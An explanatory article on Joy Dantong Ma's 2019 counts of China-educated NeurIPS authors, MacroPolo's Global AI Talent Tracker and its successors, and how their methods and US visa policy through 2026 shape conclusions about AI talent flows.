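# Joy Dantong Ma on China's AI Talent and the Global AI Talent Tracker

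## Who Joy Dantong Ma is, and how AI talent is counted

Joy Dantong Ma is a researcher on China's economy and technology. Ma's best-known work, from 2019, traces where leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers studied and where they went on to work. Ma was then at MacroPolo, a think tank on China that the Paulson Institute ran in Chicago. Ma used the author lists of NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference, to argue that the US lead in AI depends on researchers from abroad, and that China supplies more of them than any other country. MacroPolo followed this with the Global AI Talent Tracker (the Tracker), a larger dataset and interactive chart that it released in 2020 and updated in 2023. The Tracker and its results are the work of other people.

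### Why a count of authors came to matter

China's leaders treat skilled people as a strategic resource. *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) reports that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called talent "the first resource", and describes a strategy of improving education at home, drawing overseas Chinese back and recruiting foreigners. In Washington, much of the argument has been about visas. When MacroPolo launched the Tracker in June 2020, its staff cited two live proposals in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). One would have banned visas for Chinese graduate students in any science or engineering field, and the other would have suspended the program that lets foreign students work in the US for one to three years after graduating. Judging either proposal required knowing how many of the people doing leading AI research in the US it would remove.

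People are also easier to count than most of what goes into AI, because leading researchers publish under their own names and list their employers. Matt Sheehan, a colleague of Ma's at MacroPolo, wrote in *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) that talent is among the easiest parts of a country's AI capacity to measure because AI research is fairly open.

After the first Trump administration, Biden administration staff took up the question in the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). The report lists three ways to enlarge the US supply of AI talent, one of which is to attract more people trained abroad and lose fewer of those trained at home. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* whether the US is training the people who will build its main rival's AI.

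That worry and Ma's case for openness start from the same fact. Advocates of open immigration see a China-educated researcher (in these studies, someone whose undergraduate degree is from China) who works in California as a gain, with schooling that another country paid for, while advocates of restriction see a future returnee who will take American training home. Much of the dispute depends on the stay rate, the share of foreign researchers who remain in a country to work after graduate study there. So small choices about how to record a person's workplace matter more politically than they seem to.

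### MacroPolo

Henry M. Paulson Jr., a former US Treasury secretary, founded the Paulson Institute in 2011 to foster a stable relationship between the US and China. Damien Ma, a different person from Joy Dantong Ma, founded the think tank MacroPolo within the institute and led it from 2017 to 2025, according to a biography at the research firm Gavekal. MacroPolo covered China's economy, technology and politics for investors, executives and policymakers. The Paulson Institute (2020) advertised digital interactives and databases "instead of long research papers". MacroPolo's products included a LinkedIn-style directory of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and a podcast about Iowa's ties with China. In an interview for MacroPolo's third anniversary, the research fellow Houze Song said its strength was data-driven, fact-based work.

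The talent counts fit that style. Each turns a hand-built database into a few charts that a congressional aide can read and understand in five minutes. They came from an institute with a declared interest in maintaining working US–China ties. That interest is relevant to the policy advice its staff drew from the numbers, but much less to the numbers, since anyone can look up a conference's authors.

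MacroPolo closed after eight years because, according to its farewell notice, the Paulson Institute would redirect its independent research to supporting its own programs. The newest article in MacroPolo's archive, on nuclear fusion in China, dates from 28 January 2025. According to the same notice, nothing new would appear on the archived site.

By 2026 the archive's web address carried *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, the front page of a self-described "independent research platform" that offers new statistics under the old name. One of its articles, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024), has almost the same title as an article by Ma and ends with a credit to MacroPolo, but its figures are not Ma's. It puts the share of China-educated top researchers who work in China at 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019, whereas MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 34 percent.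 The article is dated November 2024, but MacroPolo's archive lists nothing between October 2024 and January 2025. The new site's figures are also inconsistent with each other. Its front page gives the share of top researchers trained in China as 47 percent, which is MacroPolo's number for 2022, while its "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* gives 38 percent. None of these newer figures should be attributed to Ma or MacroPolo.

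### From investment to tariffs to technology

Ma's early articles are about Chinese money in the US. The author page at MacroPolo lists thirteen titles, the first a short piece from April 2017 on how China's largest television maker invested in Georgia. Later that year Ma wrote about Tesla as the future of Chinese investment, the coming winter for Chinese "mega deals", and the electronics maker Foxconn's deal with Wisconsin, described in the headline as "better than you might think". The titles alone suggest that Ma tends to argue against the prevailing view. In June 2018, when others said Chinese investment in the US had collapsed, Ma argued that it had reverted to the mean.

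In 2018 Ma turned mainly to the trade war. Ma wrote about steel tariffs and the tools China could use to retaliate, and co-wrote articles with Damien Ma on washing-machine tariffs and what the conflict would cost millennial consumers. A 22-minute study of the American chip company Qualcomm and its dependence on China followed in November, three times as long as anything else on the page. The last two titles, from 2019, are on whether China was running out of ways to retaliate (June) and on China's plans for semiconductors (September). The page leaves out Ma's articles on AI talent, so its last date doesn't show when Ma stopped writing.

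Ma did her work on talent in the middle of this turn towards technology. In *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open*, she examined the 113 authors whose papers the 2018 conference had chosen for oral presentation. The article dates from early 2019. Ma mentions a new executive order on AI leadership, which President Trump signed that February, and Sheehan, who credits the count to "my colleague Joy Dantong Ma", was already citing it on 28 May. On 30 July MacroPolo published *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), which covers ten years of the conference. In the notes, the writer refers to a database of authors "I created at MacroPolo", and MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* identifies the writer as Ma, then the think tank's associate director.

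### Who wrote which study

Jeffrey Ding had counted this way before Ma. His analysis of the 2017 oral presentations, which Sheehan cites, found that 14 percent of the authors were of Chinese origin and only 1 percent worked at Chinese institutions. *The Talent*, an undated page from a MacroPolo project on China's AI capacity, also sorts oral presenters by the country of their undergraduate degree. Ma added a full count for the 2018 conference in 2019, and later a database that shows change over a decade.

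Sheehan's May 2019 article came between Ma's two. It repeats Ma's result for the oral presenters and adds Sheehan's own estimate for the much larger group of authors whose papers the conference accepted but did not choose for talks.

The Paulson Institute credits the 2020 Tracker to Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, "building on MacroPolo's analysis from 2018 and 2019", and its announcement does not mention Ma. For the 2023 update, MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) names Ruihan Huang and AJ Cortese among the main authors. The newsletter introduces the update as a sequel to the 2019 report on tenfold growth, which was Ma's, so readers can easily take them all for one study. However, Ma's July article pools ten years of conferences, while each edition of the Tracker covers a single year, 2019 and then 2022.

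### What "top 20 percent" means

In all of these studies, the analysts take the people whose papers NeurIPS accepted, draw a random sample if there are too many to research by hand, and look up where each person earned a first degree, went to graduate school and now works. They use the country of the undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin and the current affiliation as a proxy for workplace.

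Counts of AI talent use the conference's selection of papers to measure researchers' quality. Ma reports that authors submitted more than 4,800 papers in 2018 and that the organizers accepted 1,011, about one in five. They chose 30 of those for oral presentation, less than 1 percent of submissions. These ratios are the basis for the labels used throughout the literature. A "top-tier" researcher, in the top 20 percent, is an author of any accepted paper, and an "elite" researcher, in the top 1 or 2 percent, is an author of a paper chosen for oral presentation.

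Both percentages describe papers and do not rank people. A paper with ten authors puts all ten in the top tier, from the first-year student to the head of the laboratory. Researchers who submit more papers also have more chances to get in. If each paper had an independent one-in-five chance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, for a researcher with five papers. Real papers do not have equal and independent chances, so this is not an estimate for NeurIPS, but it shows how far a 20 percent acceptance rate can be from selecting the best fifth of researchers, even among those who submit. The calculation excludes people who submit nothing.

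The filter also loosened between 2019 and 2022. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), MacroPolo gives an acceptance rate of 21.6 percent for 2019, with 1,428 papers, and 25.6 percent for 2022, with 2,671. The staff kept the label "top ~20%" for both years, reasoning that the conference was still among the most selective in the field. That is defensible for comparing countries' shares but harder to defend for head counts, because a country could nearly double its number of "top-tier" researchers in those three years just by holding its share of the conference steady.

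Sheehan warned in 2019 that NeurIPS is only one conference, strongest in deep learning, and that a fuller picture would require citation counts, other conferences and machine-learning contests. NeurIPS authorship has probably become a less reliable measure of talent since then. *China is winning the AI talent race*, an article on more recent NeurIPS authors, points out that scientists in Chinese universities often need top conference papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive company laboratories. Both tendencies would raise China's share of authors even if its share of talent stayed the same. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) instead sorts 1.6 million people in 31 countries by the technical depth of their skills. This method includes engineers who never publish, but it does not use the judgment of expert reviewers.

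### Origin, and the Beijing laboratory problem

Analysts use the undergraduate degree because people list it on their CVs and personal pages, where they seldom give their birthplace or citizenship. Ma calls it "a close proxy" for country of origin, while Sheehan and Zhuang, writing six years later, call it a rough one. A student who leaves Shanghai at eighteen for a college in Michigan counts as American unless the analyst finds out where they went to high school, as Sheehan tried to do in 2019. An American citizen with an undergraduate degree from Toronto counts as foreign. Sheehan thought the first error might slightly understate the number of Chinese researchers. An error in the other direction might partly offset it, since he dropped some authors at Chinese institutions whose education he could not trace.

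The writing is often less precise than the data. Ma describes scientists with foreign first degrees as "foreign nationals" and "highly educated immigrants", and Sheehan writes "Chinese-born". The databases don't record citizenship or visa status, which immigration law is based on. Some of these scientists may have been US citizens for years.

Workplace causes more trouble, though it looks simpler. Suppose a researcher takes a first degree at Peking University, earns a PhD at Stanford and then joins Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Every study would record a Chinese origin and an American graduate education. An analyst who goes by the employer's headquarters would count the researcher as working in the US, and so as Chinese talent the US has kept, because Microsoft is an American company. An analyst who goes by the laboratory's location would count the same researcher as having returned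 to China.

This kind of career is not rare. MacroPolo treated the doctoral fellows of Microsoft Research Asia as a distinct pool of top Chinese talent. One such person can noticeably change an estimate based on a small sample. Sheehan's 2019 estimate of how many Chinese graduates of American universities stay with US institutions rests on 14 people, of whom 11 stayed, with a margin of error of 22 percentage points. Sheehan coded institutions by headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, the example Sheehan gives, counts as staying. If one of those 11 had worked there, counting by location would have lowered the stay rate from 79 to 71 percent.

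The Tracker's 2020 launch article used both rules. Its chart of who works at US institutions uses headquarters, while its chart of where China-educated researchers now are uses physical location. The invented researcher would appear in the first as part of America's imported workforce and in the second as a resident of China. Each chart is sound, but readers cannot mix their numbers. Location is the better rule for a debate about visas, which govern where people live, while headquarters is better for determining whose company directs the research and owns the result.

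Ma doesn't explain in either article whether authors are counted by where their employer is headquartered or by where they work. In the first, Ma counts authors "working at American institutions", which suggests headquarters, and in the second, those "working outside of China", which suggests location. If Ma went by headquarters in July 2019, as Sheehan had in May, some of the scientists Ma places outside China were working in Beijing.

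## Ma's 2019 counts and the case for open immigration

### The 113 authors

Ma's first article on talent, which MacroPolo published on 15 April 2019, is based on the 113 researchers who wrote the 2018 oral presentations. Ma found that 68 of them (60 percent) worked or studied at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which came second. About 33 of the 113 (29 percent) had taken their first degree in the US. Of the 68 at American institutions, 38 had first degrees from abroad. Some had come for graduate school at places like Princeton and MIT, others for jobs at companies like Google and Microsoft.

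More of the 38 came from China than from any other country. Ten of the 113 authors had first degrees from Chinese universities. Nine of the ten were already in the US, and the tenth was due to arrive within months for graduate school. The five who had finished their graduate degrees had all stayed in the US.

Ma looked up everyone, so these are exact counts. But the policy question is about future researchers, and ten people are a small sample for predicting what they will do. Suppose each China-educated graduate independently stays with probability p. The chance that five out of five stay is p⁵, which is still about 5 percent when p is 0.55, so Ma's five cases cannot rule out a true stay rate only a little above half. They are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because co-authors often share a laboratory and don't make independent choices. Jeffrey Ding's similar result for the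 2017 conference is better support than refining this calculation would be.

Ma's figure of 87 percent deserves little weight. It is the share of foreign nationals "in this cohort" who began work at an American institution after their PhDs, but Ma does not give the size of the group. About 80 of the 113 authors had foreign first degrees. If the group were all of them, about 70 would have started at American institutions, nearly twice the 38 whom Ma found there. The group is therefore probably those 38 or some of them, and most people who work in the US now can be expected to have started there.

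### Ten years of authors

Ma's July article, also for MacroPolo, was less exact but covered more people. Ma estimated that nearly 2,800 of the 15,616 authors whose papers NeurIPS had accepted over ten years, about 18 percent, were China-educated. Their number grew from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later, when they made up a quarter of all authors, partly because the conference itself had grown. Ma also found that the talent was spreading from Tsinghua and Peking University to universities such as Wuhan University and Dalian University of Technology, after Beijing had made AI a "special discipline" in 2012 and dozens of universities had set up degree programs.

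Looking up 15,616 careers by hand would take far too long, so Ma drew a sample. Because the list is finite and no name comes up twice, the number of China-educated authors in such a sample follows the hypergeometric distribution. If the list has N names, K of them China-educated, and the analyst draws n, the probability of finding exactly k is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

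The numerator counts the samples that contain k China-educated authors and n − k others, and the denominator counts all possible samples. The analyst knows N, n and k, and estimates K as N × k/n. Unlike a coin toss, each draw changes what is left on the list. This multiplies the uncertainty by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which reaches zero when the sample is the whole list. When the sample is a tenth of the list, the factor is about 0.95, so nearly all the precision comes from the size of the sample.

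Ma gives three estimates, each with a margin at 95 percent confidence:

| China-educated authors | Estimate | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,788 | ±10% | 2,509–3,067 |
| Working outside China | 2,054 | ±19% | 1,664–2,444 |
| Working in the US | 1,712 | ±23% | 1,318–2,106 |

Dividing the second estimate by the first gives 74 percent, Ma's "about three-quarters". If the total stays at 2,788 and the number abroad varies across its range, the share runs from 60 to 88 percent. Taking opposite ends of the two ranges widens this to between 54 and 97 percent, but that is too pessimistic, because a sample that by chance included too many China-educated authors would tend to inflate both numbers and leave the ratio roughly unchanged.

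Ma doesn't publish the sample size, but the margins of error allow a guess. If Ma first estimated the total and then traced where a smaller group worked, and if the two errors combine in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, then both of the wider margins fit a group of about 55 people. The share working abroad would then be between about 62 and 85 percent.

On any of these readings, most of the group was outside China, but "three-quarters" is the middle of a wide range. Ma's claim that "well over half of that talent eventually ended up in America" is less well supported. The central estimate is 61 percent, with a range of 47 to 76. "Ended up" is also too strong, because the data show only where people were working at the time and probably include doctoral students who hadn't yet had to choose where to settle.

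### Why Sheehan's estimate differs

Two months earlier, Sheehan had estimated, also for MacroPolo, where Chinese researchers with papers at a single conference worked. He identified 1,087 people with Chinese surnames among the 3,824 who wrote the 2018 papers without a talk, and researched a random sample of 69. He estimated that 955 were Chinese-born, with 59 percent at US institutions, 33 percent at Chinese ones and about 9 percent elsewhere. Ma's July estimates work out to 61 percent in the US, 26 percent in China and 12 percent elsewhere.

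So the two nearly agree about the US. They differ by seven points on China, but chance could explain the whole difference. Sheehan's stated margin of 7.8 points is appropriate for his estimate of how many authors with Chinese surnames were Chinese-born, but the split by workplace is based on only about 60 people, which implies a margin closer to 12 points.

If the gap is real, the most likely cause is that the two counts cover different periods. Ma pooled ten years of authors, many from a period when Chinese institutions placed few papers at the conference, while Sheehan looked only at the latest year. Sheehan's figure for China is higher than Ma's even though he counted employers by headquarters and dropped some untraceable authors at Chinese institutions, both of which lower his figure.

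In Sheehan's data, nearly 60 percent of these authors went to graduate school in the US and 35 percent in China, almost the same split as for their later workplaces. Much of the "leaving" in Ma's title apparently happens at about age 22, when people go abroad for graduate school on student visas.

### From the counts to open borders

Ma argues that of the five things a country needs for AI (data, policy, companies, hardware and talent), talent is the only one in which the US "definitively leads" China. That lead depends on researchers from abroad, and more of them come from China, the US's supposed rival, than from any other country. Yet Washington was making work visas harder to get in the same months that it issued an executive order on AI leadership. Ma concluded that if this continued, the US would turn from a final destination into a "way station" where researchers stop before moving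 on to its competitors, including China.

Ma asserts that talent is the main US advantage in AI without comparing it with other inputs. The US lead in advanced chips is an obvious alternative. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on talent being the main advantage, since it can be worth keeping even if the US has others.

The claim that the US imports much of its talent is well supported, at least for this conference, but the counts can't show how much the US would lose without those researchers. If American laboratories had hired fewer foreigners, they would have filled some of the places with Americans, some of whom would have written papers good enough for NeurIPS. The 38 imported researchers are therefore an upper limit on the direct loss in that group. China was the largest single source, but it supplied only about nine of them. A restriction on Chinese students alone would therefore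 affect about a quarter of the imported elite, while a general restriction on work visas would affect all of it.

The case for open immigration is weakest in its prediction of where people will go if the US turns them away. They can go to Toronto, London or Singapore, and Ma's own estimates imply that about 340 China-educated authors, one in six of those abroad, already worked in neither the US nor China. Losing a researcher to Canada is a smaller strategic setback for the US than losing one to China. Others never apply to the US, and by late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw limited signs that more of China's talented researchers were staying at home.

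A count of one year's authors also misses people who have stopped publishing because they left research for a start-up or for a company that keeps its work secret. Sheehan noted that China's technology boom was drawing Chinese engineers out of Silicon Valley and into such jobs. Ma's ten-year list keeps their names, but someone still has to find out where they are now, and a returnee at a small company in Shenzhen is harder to trace than a professor in Illinois. Both gaps would make the US look better at keeping people than it is.

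Ma's data complicate the picture of AI as a race between two national teams, because many AI researchers in the US took their first degrees in China. American officials still talk about a race between teams. In a discussion at Brookings, the host played a clip of Secretary Burgum saying that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ma also keeps the idea of a race, and writes of "competitors" and an "edge". But because researchers can move between the two countries, immigration policy affects both countries' counts. A researcher who leaves California for Beijing changes the gap between the two counts by two, while one who leaves for Toronto changes it by one.

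### The research-security objection

Advocates of restriction reply that where researchers live matters less than where their knowledge goes. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian research for its armed forces. In the proclamation he accused Beijing of using some of them as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". President Biden left the ban in place.

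State recruitment programs are the best-documented part of this case. Ma's July article mentions that Beijing's 2017 AI plan promised leading scientists special channels and competitive pay. In November 2019, investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported that contracts under the Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of these programs, gave some scientists in the US reason to hide their Chinese posts from American funders and to run "shadow labs" in China that copied their American work. If this is common, a high stay rate is not reassuring, because scientists can stay in the US and still pass on what they learn.

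The concern was still current in April 2026, when a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", at which a witness from Brookings (2026) testified. The administration has also applied the security argument to work visas in general. According to K-12 Dive, Trump's 2025 proclamation on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, presents abuse of the program as a national security threat.

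Defenders of openness answer that anyone in Beijing can read a NeurIPS paper, so excluding its author doesn't protect its contents, and that a researcher whom the US expels takes everything they know with them. They also argue that secret contracts and stolen files are matters of individual conduct, which disclosure rules and prosecutors can deal with person by person, although Sheehan pointed out in 2019 that some prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists had been mistaken.

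This answer works well for universities but less well for company laboratories, whose most valuable methods are unpublished. Neither of Ma's articles can settle the matter, because author lists contain no information about leaks. The security case seems strongest for screening people with specific ties and guarding company secrets. It gives much less support to measures that apply to every foreign graduate. Sheehan was more cautious than Ma. In May 2019 he called it "an open question" whether restrictions would protect the American advantage in elite research or damage the country's ability to attract talent, and he warned that figures on where graduates work might lag behind the policy.

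### Visa policy since 2019

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". Three months later Trump said the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students. The State Department has since revoked more than 175,000 visas as of August 2026, Greene (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*. That total covers all nationalities and visa types, and the department attributes most of it to criminal activity, so it is weak evidence about Chinese AI students. In July 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Rubio to cancel all Chinese nationals' student visas, citing alleged election interference, according to Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas*.

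A rule from the same month affects more people. It limits student visas to four years, whereas students could previously stay as long as they were enrolled. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the administration cited visa fraud and national security, and that legal experts condemned the change. Many PhDs take longer than four years, so doctoral students will often have to request more time partway through. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) describes growing worry among Chinese students already in the US and those planning to go.

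The fight over H-1B visas has been mostly about money. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas, which had typically cost employers $2,000 to $5,000. A Washington judge upheld the fee that December (Fortune, 2025), but in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin, ruling for 20 states, voided it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Sorokin found Congress had never authorized such a tax, and that in July the appeals court refused to suspend his ruling while the government appeals. In September Trump nevertheless extended the blocked fee to September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

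This fee mattered less for the people in Ma's counts than its size suggests. It never applied to foreigners already in the US on student visas, the usual route from an American PhD to an American laboratory, and few employers paid it. Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025) describes a final rule that replaced the random H-1B lottery with one weighted toward higher wages, which probably helps well-paid AI researchers.

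Two newer proposals target graduates. One is the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August 2026, which would charge $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual H-1B quota. The blocked fee, by contrast, spared most people already in the country, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another law firm, Ogletree, says that universities and nonprofit research bodies would be exempt from the proposed fee and that a final rule would apply to petitions companies file in 2027.

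The other proposal concerns Optional Practical Training (OPT), a program that lets students work for a year after graduation, with a two-year extension for some science and engineering graduates. In October, DHS proposed in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) to charge colleges $70,000 for a student's first OPT and $30,000 for each later one, to combat fraud and protect American workers. Dozens of colleges objected that they couldn't pay, and that passing the bill to students would create a "pay-to-play" system, as Alonso (2026) reports in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*. Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, accepts that OPT fraud is serious but argues that the department may recover only its actual costs and hasn't tied the fee to any. As of 11 November 2026, the fee was still a proposal.

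If both rules took effect, the college and the employer would together pay $203,265 in new fees for a foreign computer scientist who used all three years of OPT and then joined a company on an H-1B. The same graduate could take a university post without the H-1B charge, or a job in Toronto or Beijing without either charge.

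## The Global AI Talent Tracker, 2020 to 2026

### The 2020 edition

For the first edition of the Tracker, Sheehan and Banerjee traced 675 authors of NeurIPS 2019 papers from first degree to current job.

Accounts of how they chose the 675 authors differ slightly. The newsletter article *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* says they picked authors at random, while the blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) says they picked papers at random and looked up everyone who wrote them. A random sample of 675 people gives a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points on a share near 60 percent. If they sampled papers, the margin is wider, perhaps by half, because co-authors tend to work in the same country and each additional one therefore adds little information about where researchers live.

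The main result was that American institutions employed 59 percent of top-tier researchers, compared with 10.6 percent for China and 10.2 percent for Europe. About two-thirds of the researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees abroad, and MacroPolo found that most of those had come to the US for graduate school. Americans made up 31 percent of the researchers at US institutions and China-educated researchers 27 percent, while India and Europe accounted for 11 percent each.

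China had educated 29 percent of all the authors, more than any other country, and the US had educated 20 percent. Of the China-educated group, 34 percent were in China and 56 percent were in the US. Of those who had finished graduate school in the US, 88 percent had stayed to work there and 10 percent had gone back to China. This stay rate is much more reliable than Ma's five out of five or Sheehan's 11 out of 14. But it averages over recent graduates, mid-career researchers and veterans, so it partly reflects decisions people made long before 2019, at a time when China had few jobs in leading AI research.

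### Three visa scenarios

The launch article also examined what the 2020 visa proposals might do, assuming that everyone who lost a visa would return to the country where they earned their first degree.

If the US rescinded the visas of all international students, it would lose more than 60 percent of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20 percent of its top-tier researchers overall. If it rescinded only Chinese students' visas, it would lose 32 percent of its top-tier AI students, and the number of such students in China would more than triple. The tripling is based on very few people. The percentages imply that the sample contained about 120 students in the US, about 40 of them Chinese. Adding 40 could more than triple China's number only if the sample had fewer than 20 students in China to begin with.

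In the last scenario, every China-educated researcher leaves the US, including those with settled careers. MacroPolo calculated that the US would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers and that its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. Out of every 100 top-tier researchers, 59 worked in the US and 10.6 in China, a lead of 48.4. If 29 percent of those in the US (17.1) moved to China, the US would have 41.9 and China 27.7, reducing the lead to 14.2. That is a drop of 71 percent, slightly more than two-thirds. With the 27 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang later gave for the same workforce, the drop is 66 percent.

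Half of that effect depends on where the researchers go. If the same 17.1 researchers all moved to Canada, Britain or Singapore, the US lead would shrink by only 35 percent. The scenario is close to a worst case for the US, and it also assumes that no American laboratory would fill the vacancies.

In 2019, Sheehan had called the effect of restrictions an open question. He was less cautious at the launch, saying in the Paulson Institute's announcement that the American advantage "will disappear" if the US begins closing its doors to foreign researchers.

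### 2022: more researchers at home

In MacroPolo's 2023 update, which covered NeurIPS 2022 authors, the China-educated share was 47 percent, up from 29 percent three years earlier. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 42 percent of authors were at US institutions in 2022 and 28 percent were at Chinese institutions, more than double China's 2019 share.

The update also reported that 42 percent of researchers were working outside the country of their first degree, a fall of 13 points. The 2020 article had given 53 percent, which makes the fall 11 points. MacroPolo may have revised its 2019 figure to 55 percent, but the share fell either way.

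The fall is more striking than it looks. In 2019 China-educated researchers were more likely than others to work abroad, so their growing share should have pushed the total up. Let c be the China-educated share of all authors, a the proportion of them who work abroad, and b the proportion of everyone else who does. The total working abroad is

$$T = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

For 2019, c is 0.29, a is 0.66 and T is 0.53, which makes b about 0.48. If people had behaved in 2022 as they did in 2019, only c would have changed, to 0.47, and the total would have been

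$$0.47 \times 0.66 + 0.53 \times 0.48 \approx 0.56$$

The actual figure was 14 points lower, so a larger share of authors must have been working in their home countries. China accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, based on the later finding that 57 percent of China-educated authors were working in China in 2022. The rest comes from other countries such as India, where nearly all India-educated researchers worked abroad in 2019 but a fifth worked in India by 2022.

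The number of researchers "working at home" can rise even if nobody changes their plans. A doctoral student in Wuhan who would never have emigrated, and who would have published at another venue in 2019, enters the count by getting a paper into NeurIPS. The update's data can't distinguish this from a real decline in emigration.

### 2025: China passes the US

MacroPolo closed before producing a third edition. Its founder Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They used NeurIPS 2025 and found that China had overtaken the US as the country where the largest share of these researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares as 40.6 percent for China and 34.2 percent for the US.

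| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| China-educated | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figures are ranges because Damien Ma and Yang's numbers for that year differ slightly from those published earlier by MacroPolo and by Sheehan and Zhuang. Damien Ma and Yang also call all accepted authors "elite", so news headlines about China's lead in elite talent do not refer to the small group of oral presenters that Ma studied in 2019.

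The method also changed. Damien Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, about 40 percent. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the data came from researchers' own entries of their career histories on OpenReview, the conference's submission website, and that people checked the output of the AI tools that processed them. With a sample this large, sampling error is about one percentage point. The bigger risk is that researchers who fill in a complete history differ from those who don't. If authors in China were 19 percent likelier than authors in the US to have a usable history, the two countries would actually have equal numbers.

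The Carnegie sample may include too few Google employees. In its ranking of institutions, Peking University comes first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites another ranking of authors at the same conference, in which Tsinghua comes first and Google second. A shortage of Google employees in the Carnegie sample might explain the difference, but so might different ways of sharing credit among co-authors. China's narrow lead in 2025 is therefore less certain than the trend since 2022. Bias could explain that whole change only if it had doubled China's count relative to America's.

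The larger sample improves the estimates for small countries. In *Regional Dives*, a supplement to the 2023 update, MacroPolo warned that its Middle East sample had fewer than 35 people and reported that Singapore had lost 65 percent of its top-tier talent since 2019. Three years later, Damien Ma and Yang placed two Singaporean universities in the top twenty, and it is hard to know how much of that swing is real.

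Readers looking for the new edition may instead find the unreliable "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* at the archive's web address. It shows the share of China-educated researchers who work in China falling since 2019, but in the real series that share doubled.

### A smaller share of a larger pool

Carnegie found that China-educated researchers' share of the US workforce rose by another four points between 2022 and 2025, even though more of them are staying in China. Nikkei Asia puts the share at 38 percent in 2022, so it would have been about 42 percent in 2025.

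The US depends on China-educated researchers more than it did when Ma wrote, but attracts a much smaller proportion of them. This is possible because China's pool has grown so much. If 42 percent of the authors in the US are China-educated, they make up about 14 percent of all authors worldwide, or a quarter of the China-educated group. In 2019 the US had 56 percent of that group, but the conference had only about 5,000 authors then and has more than 25,000 now. The number of China-educated authors in the US has therefore risen from roughly 800 to 3,700, while the number in China has risen from about 500 to 10,000.

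Two widely repeated numbers from the Carnegie study count residents, whenever they moved, although both sound like measures of movement in 2025. The first is what Damien Ma and Yang describe as a "30:1" balance of talent flows. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) puts it as 30 Chinese researchers in the US for every one who made the opposite journey. The smaller group probably includes Chinese citizens who took a bachelor's degree in America and went home. The second number is a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the US. It matches the difference between the share of the sample that the US employs (34 percent) and the share it educated (13 percent), since 21 percent of about 10,000 people is roughly 2,100.

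### Those already in the US and those who might come

Whether the US is losing foreign researchers depends on how many stay and how many arrive. If a country has S foreign researchers, a fraction r of them stay each year, and A more arrive, it will have rS + A the next year. Visa policy can cut A quickly while r hardly changes.

Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention, r, by looking up where the Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the original 2019 sample were working in late 2025. Of exactly 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. At this rate, ignoring retirement, the group would take 30 years to halve even if nobody new arrived. With only 100 people, the true six-year retention rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent, and some of the 87 may work in Beijing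 for American companies. This is still the best evidence on retention, because it follows the same people instead of comparing one year's authors with another's.

Most of these researchers stayed in the US, which is surprising given what they lived through. Sheehan and Zhuang list visa delays and indictments that later collapsed, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of Chinese university researchers said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Of the 87, 41 now work for companies, more than half of them at the largest technology firms, and 40 are professors. Ma had feared that the US would become a "way station", but for this generation it mostly hasn't been one.

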